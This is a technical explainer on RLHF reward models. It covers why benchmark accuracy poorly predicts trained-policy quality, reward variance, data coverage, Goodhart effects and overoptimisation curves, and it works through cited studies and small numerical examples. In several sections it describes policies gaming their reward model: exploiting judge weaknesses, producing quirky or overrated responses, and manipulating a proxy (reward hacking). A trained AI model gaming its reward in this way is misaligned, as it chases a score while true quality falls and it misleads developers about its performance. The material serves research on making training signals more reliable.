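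However, the users' votes in the test came from the same website as the votes on the trained policies, so a shared taste for headings and bullet points, for example, could raise both scores. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on users' votes fell slightly, but those with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change. Among the checkable answers, accuracy on maths was the best predictor.

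### Can a more accurate reward model be worse?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small language models from Google's T5 family to write long answers to factual questions. They saved reward models at many points during training to get a range of accuracies, which ran from 49% to 69% for the models that scored relevance. They ran PPO with these reward models and stopped a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point. For each of relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, the best policy came from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the accuracy range.

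The experiment's main weakness is its measure of the policies. It treated the scores of three other reward models as the truth, but these models were only 70% accurate on relevance, 78% on factual accuracy and 71% on completeness. The best reward models used for training had almost exactly the same accuracy. When a policy trained with a 69%-accurate reward model gets a low score from a 70%-accurate one, either reward model could be wrong.

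Chance could also produce this pattern. In a series of reward models, many have middling accuracy and only one is the most accurate, so if the results were mostly noise, the best policy would probably come from a middling one. The experiment shows that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best choice, but it gives developers little reason to prefer a less accurate one.

Developers of larger models have also found reward-model benchmarks to be unreliable guides in their own work. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 team remarked in late 2024 that scores on these benchmarks didn't accurately predict how well the resulting policies would perform. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests for which an LLM judge scores the responses. Larger reward models did better in that work,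 and one with 7 billion parameters was prone to reward hacking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) starts from such results and develops a theory of which other properties matter.

### Newer tests that claim to predict better

A generative reward model writes out reasons for its verdict, so researchers can check both. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is kind and practical, and the other is cold and clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the kind reply, but its stated reason is that the reply has a bulleted list. An accuracy test would count this as a success, but a policy trained with this reward model might learn to add bullet points.

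Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent benchmarks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one of the three accuracy benchmarks, RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B also comes from the same model family as the policy, which may explain part of the difference.

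The researchers then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound. Across their training runs, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

Much of that contrast comes from the one run that collapsed. Among the six other reward models for which the paper lists full results, ordinary accuracy correlates with the outcome at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92, a much smaller gap. The stricter score also depends on a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them.

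*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with two responses of similar general quality, one that meets the user's personal criteria and one designed to ignore them. The best reward model chose correctly about 75% of the time.

To test whether the benchmark predicts results, the researchers used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. An LLM judge then scored the responses against each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking of the reward models and the ranking based on the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier sets of personalised comparisons, the correlation was at most 0.14.

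This evidence makes it hard to accept Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With only six reward models, about a quarter of random orderings would have a correlation of 0.37 or more. The benchmark does well on measures that give extra weight to the top of the ranking because it identified the best reward model. But the least accurate of the six, a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, came second with both methods, while the more accurate 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model came last with both. PPO with the 20-billion-parameter model lowered the policy's score from 0.14 to 0.08.

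The researchers defend their rankings by pointing out that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 pairs in each subject area. This makes the accuracy figures precise, but the sample is still only six reward models.

The same problem affects *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling conversations. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2, and the paper concludes that PRMB is the more reliable guide. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were compared, so moving one or two of them a couple of places in the rankings could remove the difference. The outcome measure was also narrow, since it scored how closely each chosen response resembled a counsellor's reference answer.

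### Why the correlations differ so much

| Study | Reward models | Method | How researchers measured the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes from the public | Negative for RewardBench, up to 0.80 for users' votes |
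| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | An LLM judge | 0.37 (Spearman) |

Some of the variation comes from the training method. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so it resembles an accuracy test more closely than PPO does. When Wen and colleagues used a moderate KL penalty to limit how much PPO changed the policy, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.67.

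The range of reward models in the sample matters at least as much. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the published scores correlate with the results at about 0.7. Without the worst reward model, the correlation drops to 0.2. Among the 14 reward models that scored 49.8 or more, it is about −0.7, largely because of the lineage effect. The −0.7 figure is probably the most relevant to someone choosing among good reward models from different developers, and the 0.7 figure to someone checking for a serious fault.

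The answer also depends on how the outcome is measured. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward has the same underlying model and nearly the same training data as the proxies, which probably makes the results more predictable than human verdicts would be. An average over benchmarks can hide a trade-off. All six policies that Lai and colleagues list improved on three tests of general conversation and instruction following but got worse on problems from a 2025 maths competition. Giving more weight to maths could change which reward model looks best. None of these experiments had people check the trained policies for honesty or safety, so the correlations mostly concern general usefulness.

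### How much nine or seventeen runs can settle

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category before they identified the best predictors. With nine models, a measure unrelated to the outcome has a one-in-20 chance of a correlation beyond 0.67 in either direction, so a few of the high correlations could be due to chance.

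Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only ten policies for each method. Their paper gives two sets of results for PPO with the same ten reward models and no KL penalty, with Spearman correlations of 0.61 and 0.48.

Most of the experiments also use one main training run for each reward model, so they can't separate the effect of the reward model from ordinary variation between runs. Two of Malik and colleagues' reward models have the same listed recipe, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That 0.8-point difference is most of the 1.2-point spread across the nine policies on the plateau, so their order probably means very little.

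The result for 113 reward models is much more precise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.82 to 0.91, although many of the reward models are closely related. Testing that many was practical because best-of-N needs no training and the researchers could reuse the same 16 responses for every reward model. Measuring a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.1 for PPO would take nearly 200 separate training runs.

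Small experiments can still disprove a general rule. Lai and colleagues showed with two runs that nearly equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar results, and Malik and colleagues showed with three Llama-based reward models that the top scorer on a benchmark can be a poor choice for PPO. Experiments this small can't establish which alternative test is best, or how large the lineage effect would be for other model families.

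## Why can an accurate reward model still be a poor training signal?

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but the policy changes in proportion to those gaps during training. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test, and training can move the policy towards responses that the test hardly contains. The harm from a particular mistake depends on what the policy tends to produce, so a reward model that works well for one policy can fail with another.

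### The size of the gaps

Suppose a policy has five possible answers to a prompt. It gives four of them equally often and the fifth almost never. Two reward models, P and Q, score them as follows:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 25% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| D | 25% | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
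| E | Almost 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

P ranks all ten pairs correctly. Q wrongly puts A above B and C, so it gets 8 out of 10.

A language model computes numbers called logits and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, changes these logits. In the simplest case, each answer y has its own logit θ(y), and a small training step changes it in proportion to

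π(y) · [r(y) − r̄]

Here π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the policy's average score. An answer that scores above average becomes more likely, and this happens faster if the policy already gives it often. Raising θ(y) slightly also changes the average true reward, in proportion to π(y) · [g(y) − ḡ], where g is the true reward and ḡ is its average. Multiplying the two effects and adding over all the answers gives the initial speed of improvement:

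speed = Σ π(y)² · [r(y) − r̄] · [g(y) − ḡ]

The average true reward is 0.125, and each of the common answers has π(y)² = 1/16. E contributes almost nothing.

- For P, the average score is 0.015, and the speed is (1/16) × [(−0.015)(−1.125) + (−0.005)(−0.125) + (0.005)(0.375) + (0.015)(0.875)] = 0.0325/16, or 0.0020.
- For Q, the average score is 0.35, and the speed is (1/16) × [(−0.05)(−1.125) + (−0.35)(−0.125) + (−0.25)(0.375) + (0.65)(0.875)] = 0.575/16, or 0.036.

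Training on Q therefore raises the true reward about 18 times as fast as training on P, despite Q's two mistakes. Part of the difference comes from scale, since P's scores span 1.03 points and Q's span 2. If we stretch P's scores to the same range, Q is still about 9 times as fast. This is because some 97% of P's range lies between E and the other answers, and the policy almost never gives E.

The training algorithm matters too. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With exact averages over the four common answers, this would make P about twice as fast as Q. But when the scores contain random errors, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those errors too.

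Longer training doesn't necessarily make up for small gaps. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, the ideal policy for P gives D only 29% of the time, and the average true reward rises from 0.125 to 0.21. The ideal policy for Q gives D more than 99% of the time, and its average true reward is almost 1. A developer using P could choose a smaller β, but couldn't tell from P's perfect accuracy that a smaller β was needed.

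Large gaps between scores can also do harm. If Q scored A at 0.99 instead of 0.3, it would rank the five answers in the same order, so its accuracy would stay at 80%. But the true reward would fall at first, because training would promote the worst of the common answers almost as strongly as the best.

### Low reward variance makes training slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the gaps by reward variance. This is the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score, across the responses the policy gives to a prompt. In the example, the variance is about 0.0001 for P and 0.15 for Q.

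Their first theorem sets a minimum on the training time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by some amount γ:

t ≥ K / V^(1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. K depends on γ and on the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how much the model's logits change when its parameters change. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The result holds for ordinary language models that generate one token at a time, and for the true reward as well as the learned one.

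An accurate reward model can still be a poor training signal because the gradient is close to zero when all the likely responses get similar scores. The higher derivatives are provably small too, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly. In principle, the logits could become much more sensitive to the parameters during training and offset this, but Razin and colleagues found no sign of it in their experiments.

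The second theorem shows that accuracy doesn't determine speed. It assumes a simpler policy, with a separate logit for each of n possible responses. For any starting policy π₀ and any time T, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes longer than T to raise the average true reward by γ. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/n for which

t ≤ K′ / π₀(y\*)

Here y\* is a response whose true reward is more than γ above the starting average, and K′ depends on γ. The accurate reward model puts the responses the policy is likely to generate in the right order but gives them almost the same score. The inaccurate one scores y\* much higher than any other response and ranks the rest in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%.

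These constructions are extreme, and no developer would end up with the second reward model by accident. But a more general version of the theorem covers almost every combination of two accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy, including the highest, there are reward models that train a policy quickly and others that train it slowly.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The paper extends the analysis to GRPO. For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. It is 0.25 for a task that the policy solves half the time and about 0.01 for one that it solves 99% of the time. The theorem guarantees improvement only in the reward used for training, so high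 variance helps only when the scores are broadly right.

### Testing the theory on a language model

Razin and colleagues tested their theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A public reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the reward models were put on a common scale for the comparison:

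| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then trained the policy three times with each reward model, using a policy-gradient method similar to PPO. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was negative: −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

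The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward model worked better than training directly on the gold reward. That advantage was temporary, because the gold reward levelled off sooner in runs with learned reward models.

The correlations come from only six reward models, so the 0.83 has a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlations for accuracy also depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow at training the policy. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five in the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The sixth is better evidence because it ranks responses perfectly but gives them similar scores.

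Of the five learned reward models in the table, the one trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on that dataset, but it was the worst at ranking the policy's own responses and gave them the most similar scores. A developer who compared the models on a benchmark built from other models' responses could easily choose this one without noticing the problem.

Multiplying every score by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but it also magnifies the noise in the gradient, which the algorithm estimates from a limited sample of responses. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling didn't change the pattern.

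### Mistakes that help and mistakes that don't matter

Some wrong scores do more damage than others, which variance doesn't capture. Shang and colleagues identify which errors matter for policy-gradient training. If a response scores below the policy's average, its exact score usually makes little difference, because training is already making it less likely, unless it is actually the best response. Giving a bad response the highest score leads to reward hacking, but even a middling score can do harm if the policy produces that response often.

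An accurate reward model can still be a poor training signal because training favours responses that are already common. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response and then stalls. With a reward model that mistakenly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. They prove that this mistake can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

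The proof assumes that the responses have nothing in common, so making one more likely doesn't directly make another more likely. Real answers often share features, and if the mediocre response resembles the best one, training the model toward it may not hinder learning the best one.

The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow formatting rules, such as starting a response with a verb, two at a time. Giving half a point for each rule sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. But with some other pairs, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so the theory doesn't give a simple way to choose between them.

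They also used the theory to modify the accuracy test so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. To test this, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The modified accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that increase was still below 0.4, and negative in some settings.

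### Errors on responses that the test rarely contains

A wrong score for a very rare response has little effect early in training. Shang and colleagues prove this, but only for a limited training time, and the response must be exponentially rarer as that time increases. Under stronger optimisation, the effect of such errors depends on coverage, meaning how well the data used to train and test a reward model represents the responses that the policy may end up producing.

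Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit on how misleading the average score can be:

|average score − average true reward| ≤ C × ε

The averages are over the trained policy's responses. The root mean squared error, ε, is a typical size of the reward model's error on its training distribution. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how far the trained policy has moved from that distribution. It is the root mean square, over the training distribution, of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the training distribution.

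In the earlier example, the reward model is wrong only about a quirk found in one response in a thousand. Suppose it correctly scores ordinary responses 0.5 but gives quirky ones 1 when they deserve 0. Then ε is √(1/1,000), or about 0.03, so the reward model looks very accurate. If training leads the policy to give only quirky responses, C is √1,000, or about 32. The product of ε and C is 1, which is exactly how much the reward model now overrates the policy. The average score has risen from about 0.5 to 1, while the true reward has fallen from about 0.5 to 0.

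A KL penalty may not prevent this. The KL divergence for such a policy is only the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 7, so the penalty grows much more slowly than the possible error. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives quirky responses 13% of the time when β is 0.1 and 96% of the time when β is 0.05.

Prompts can change as well as responses. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for responses. If medical questions make up 10% of the prompts in the preference data but all of them in later use, the prompt coefficient is √10, so this change alone could multiply the error by about 3.

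Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that low average error can coexist with a large loss of true reward. They imagine an algorithm that can draw responses from a starting policy, see their probabilities and look up their scores, but can't see the true reward. They compare it with a better policy π\*, and find that in some cases the algorithm must fall short by at least

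¼ · √(C\* · ε²)

Here C\* is the ratio of a response's probability under π\* to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over π\*'s responses. If C\* is 1,000 and the mean squared error ε² is 0.001, the loss is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the starting policy produces good responses this rarely, the reward model can misjudge them with little effect on its average error, and its scores then don't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

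Low error does guarantee a small loss in some cases, for example when good responses are already fairly common under the starting policy and the algorithm is cautious about rare responses with high scores. Huang and colleagues give such an algorithm and prove that its loss is at most a constant times √(C\* · ε²). If C\* is 10 instead of 1,000, this limit is ten times smaller. They also point out that the usual KL penalty can fail to provide the same guarantee, whatever β is.

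Caution matters because it reduces how much the data has to cover. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a cautious algorithm with a greedy one that picks the highest-scoring response. The greedy algorithm's guarantee requires good data coverage of every policy it might choose, while the cautious algorithm's guarantee requires good coverage of only the target policy. But the cautious algorithm also needs a useful advance estimate of how wrong the reward model could be, which is hard to get.

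A limit on the worst error, rather than the average error, removes the need for coverage. If every score is within 0.05 of the true reward, the highest-scoring response can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the first by at most 0.05 and underrate the second by at most 0.05. But no finite test can establish such a limit for all the responses a language model could write.

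*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward can barely change the best achievable score but completely change which policy achieves it. If two answers have almost equal scores, a difference of 0.001 can decide which one the ideal policy always gives. This may matter a great deal if the reward leaves something out. A reward that checks only the final answer to a maths problem doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a guess with an invented justification, so a slight bonus for brevity could lead the policy to prefer the guess.

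These theorems explain how training can go wrong better than they predict how often it will. If training has made the policy's typical responses 22,000 times more probable, C is about 150 in Tang and colleagues' formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is then informative only if the reward model's typical error is below 0.007. Developers can't measure that error directly, because preference data records choices rather than true rewards.

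### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance and coverage both depend on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In the five-answer example, suppose another policy gives E half the time and the other four answers equally often. P's large gap between E and the other answers is now useful. Training with Q is only 1.4 times as fast as training with P on the original scores, and when both sets of scores are rescaled to the same range, training with P is 1.4 times as fast.

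The third theorem of Razin and colleagues makes this general. Take two good responses, y₁ and y₂, and two reward models. The first gives a high score only to y₁, and the second only to y₂. Now take a policy that often produces y₁ but almost never y₂:

π₀(y₁) ≥ c and π₀(y₂) ≤ 1/T²

With the first reward model, the time needed to raise the true reward by γ stays below a fixed limit. With the second, it grows at least in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large. For policies that often produce y₂ but almost never y₁, the result is reversed. All these policies start with the same average true reward, so their initial quality doesn't explain the difference.

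To test this, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 language models with four public reward models. The reward model that led to the highest gold reward varied between language models. Malik and colleagues found a lineage effect, in which reward models built on Llama worked poorly for a Tulu policy. Low variance or poor coverage might also explain this effect, but their experiment didn't isolate the cause.

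### What accuracy is still good for

Accuracy still matters, because a reward model with high variance but poor accuracy moves the policy quickly in a direction that may be wrong. One of the four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and, as expected from the theory, produced the largest increases in its own score. But it was inaccurate, scoring 65 on RewardBench compared with 91 for the best of the four, and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

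Razin and colleagues also argue that accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. In their experiments, policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from their starting point. Their theorems about speed matter most in short training runs, which are common in RLHF because developers want to stop before the gold reward begins to fall. In a longer run, a policy trained with a slow but accurate reward model could eventually reach a higher gold reward than one trained with a faster model.

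For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. It ranks the N responses in the same order as the true reward, so it picks the best of them. The size of the gaps between its scores doesn't matter, because best-of-N uses only the order. In the five-answer example, best-of-2 sampling from the original policy gives an average true reward of 0.53 with P and 0.22 with Q, so P is clearly better here, even though it was 18 times slower in training. This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

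But the guarantee requires a perfect ranking. Huang and colleagues prove that with an imperfect reward model, the loss from best-of-N can grow roughly in proportion to √(N · ε²), even when good responses are common under the starting policy.

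## What happens as a model is optimised harder against the same reward?

The score used in training keeps rising. True quality usually rises with it at first, then levels off, and in many experiments it later falls. How soon this happens depends on the size of the reward model, how much preference data it was trained on, and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### The curves from 2022

In their experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues found one formula that fitted best-of-N sampling and another that fitted reinforcement learning:

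best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain is the increase in average gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. A larger α means a faster early rise, and a larger β means losses build up sooner. Both are fitted and depend on the proxy and the method. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

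For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. It falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 and disappears when it is 16. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching the peak would take about 147 responses to each prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million.

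For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. A small drop in β, to 0.4, moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gain there to 1.79. In the experiments, a single value of α worked for every size of proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. The formula doesn't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

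Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6). The formula then predicted the results well when they ran N = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10).

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, the top one was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model evidently makes mistakes on riddles too, since it scored the potholes answer higher than "A sponge".

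Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

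Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

### Tests with larger models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with a much larger gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples that the gold judge had scored from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that gave a score directly, the training score kept rising while the gold score began to fall, as in 2022. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score rose too, but largely because the policies had learned to produce responses that the gold judge also overrated.

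Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of stories, using Reddit votes to label the better story in each pair. Its choices matched the votes on other pairs 79% of the time. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used them to compare new stories from policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

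In one run with a judge that reasoned before each verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. Across eight runs with reasoning judges, the gold rating fell by an average of 130 points from its peak to the end of the run, compared with 60 points for judges that answered directly. Part of these drops is probably noise, because the highest of several dozen noisy ratings will usually be above the last one.

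Larger policies peaked earlier when the judge reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. A more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses sooner, but each size was run only once. Variety also had little effect on the gold evaluator's ratings. In one run with a direct-answer judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage had the same opening line.

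### Why quality falls instead of just levelling off

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise in the score. Suppose the score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions. The average true reward of responses with score s is then

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

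The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the true reward X from the score, which is the covariance of X and the score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X). If the error's variance is a quarter of the true reward's, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%. Responses that score 5 points above average then have a true reward only 4 points above average, on average. Similarly, the student with the top exam mark is probably good but was probably also lucky.

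Noise of this kind makes gains smaller than the score suggests, but it can't cause a decline, because the fraction is always positive and a higher score therefore means higher average quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline and β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between score and quality weakens or reverses far from the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the preference data, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps.

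The earlier example of a reward model that is wrong only about a quirk in one response in 1,000 shows how true reward can rise and then fall as optimisation increases. Suppose the true reward of ordinary responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while responses with the quirk have a true reward of −1 but always get the highest scores from the reward model.

| N in best-of-N | Chance of choosing a quirky response | Average true reward |
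|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 86% | −0.4 |

At first, best-of-N mostly finds better ordinary responses. Their improvement slows as N grows, while the chance of including a quirky response keeps increasing.

The classification has two more kinds. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

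### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome can depend on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. In their first theorem, they prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

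Suppose the chance of a score above x under the original policy is 1/x³. A new policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) − 0.01, or 0.15. Another policy could raise the chance of a score above one million to one in 100,000. This also adds at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

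If the scores had a light-tailed distribution, with a probability of e^(−x) of exceeding x, each of these changes would have a KL divergence of about 10, so the penalty would discourage them.

Both policies behave like the starting policy at least 99% of the time, so their true quality may barely change. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, the score can grow without limit while the average true reward stays no higher than at the start. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the term means only that training fails to improve the true reward.

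If the error in the training reward is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger reward model would score unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

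If ordinary reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably happens because the reward model's errors depend on true quality, so the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad, as in the quirk example. They acknowledge that a stronger search might still find enormous scores, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

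A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of the reward, but this can create a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading system's reward has a lower limit, all losses past that limit get the same reward, so the system has no incentive to avoid even larger ones.

### What a KL penalty can do

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and a stronger penalty only made the policies stop sooner. At a given KL divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs but about the same gold scores, however strong the penalty. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

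Later results differ on whether a KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues found that adding one didn't improve their policies, so they left it out by default. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the penalty weight in their DPO-style training from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. In that study, the penalty was unnecessary only with a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses.

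These findings are compatible if the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves. It would then only slow improvement in a run that would end before the peak, but prevent some of the decline in a run that would go well past it. A developer who can't observe true quality can't tell which kind of run they have.

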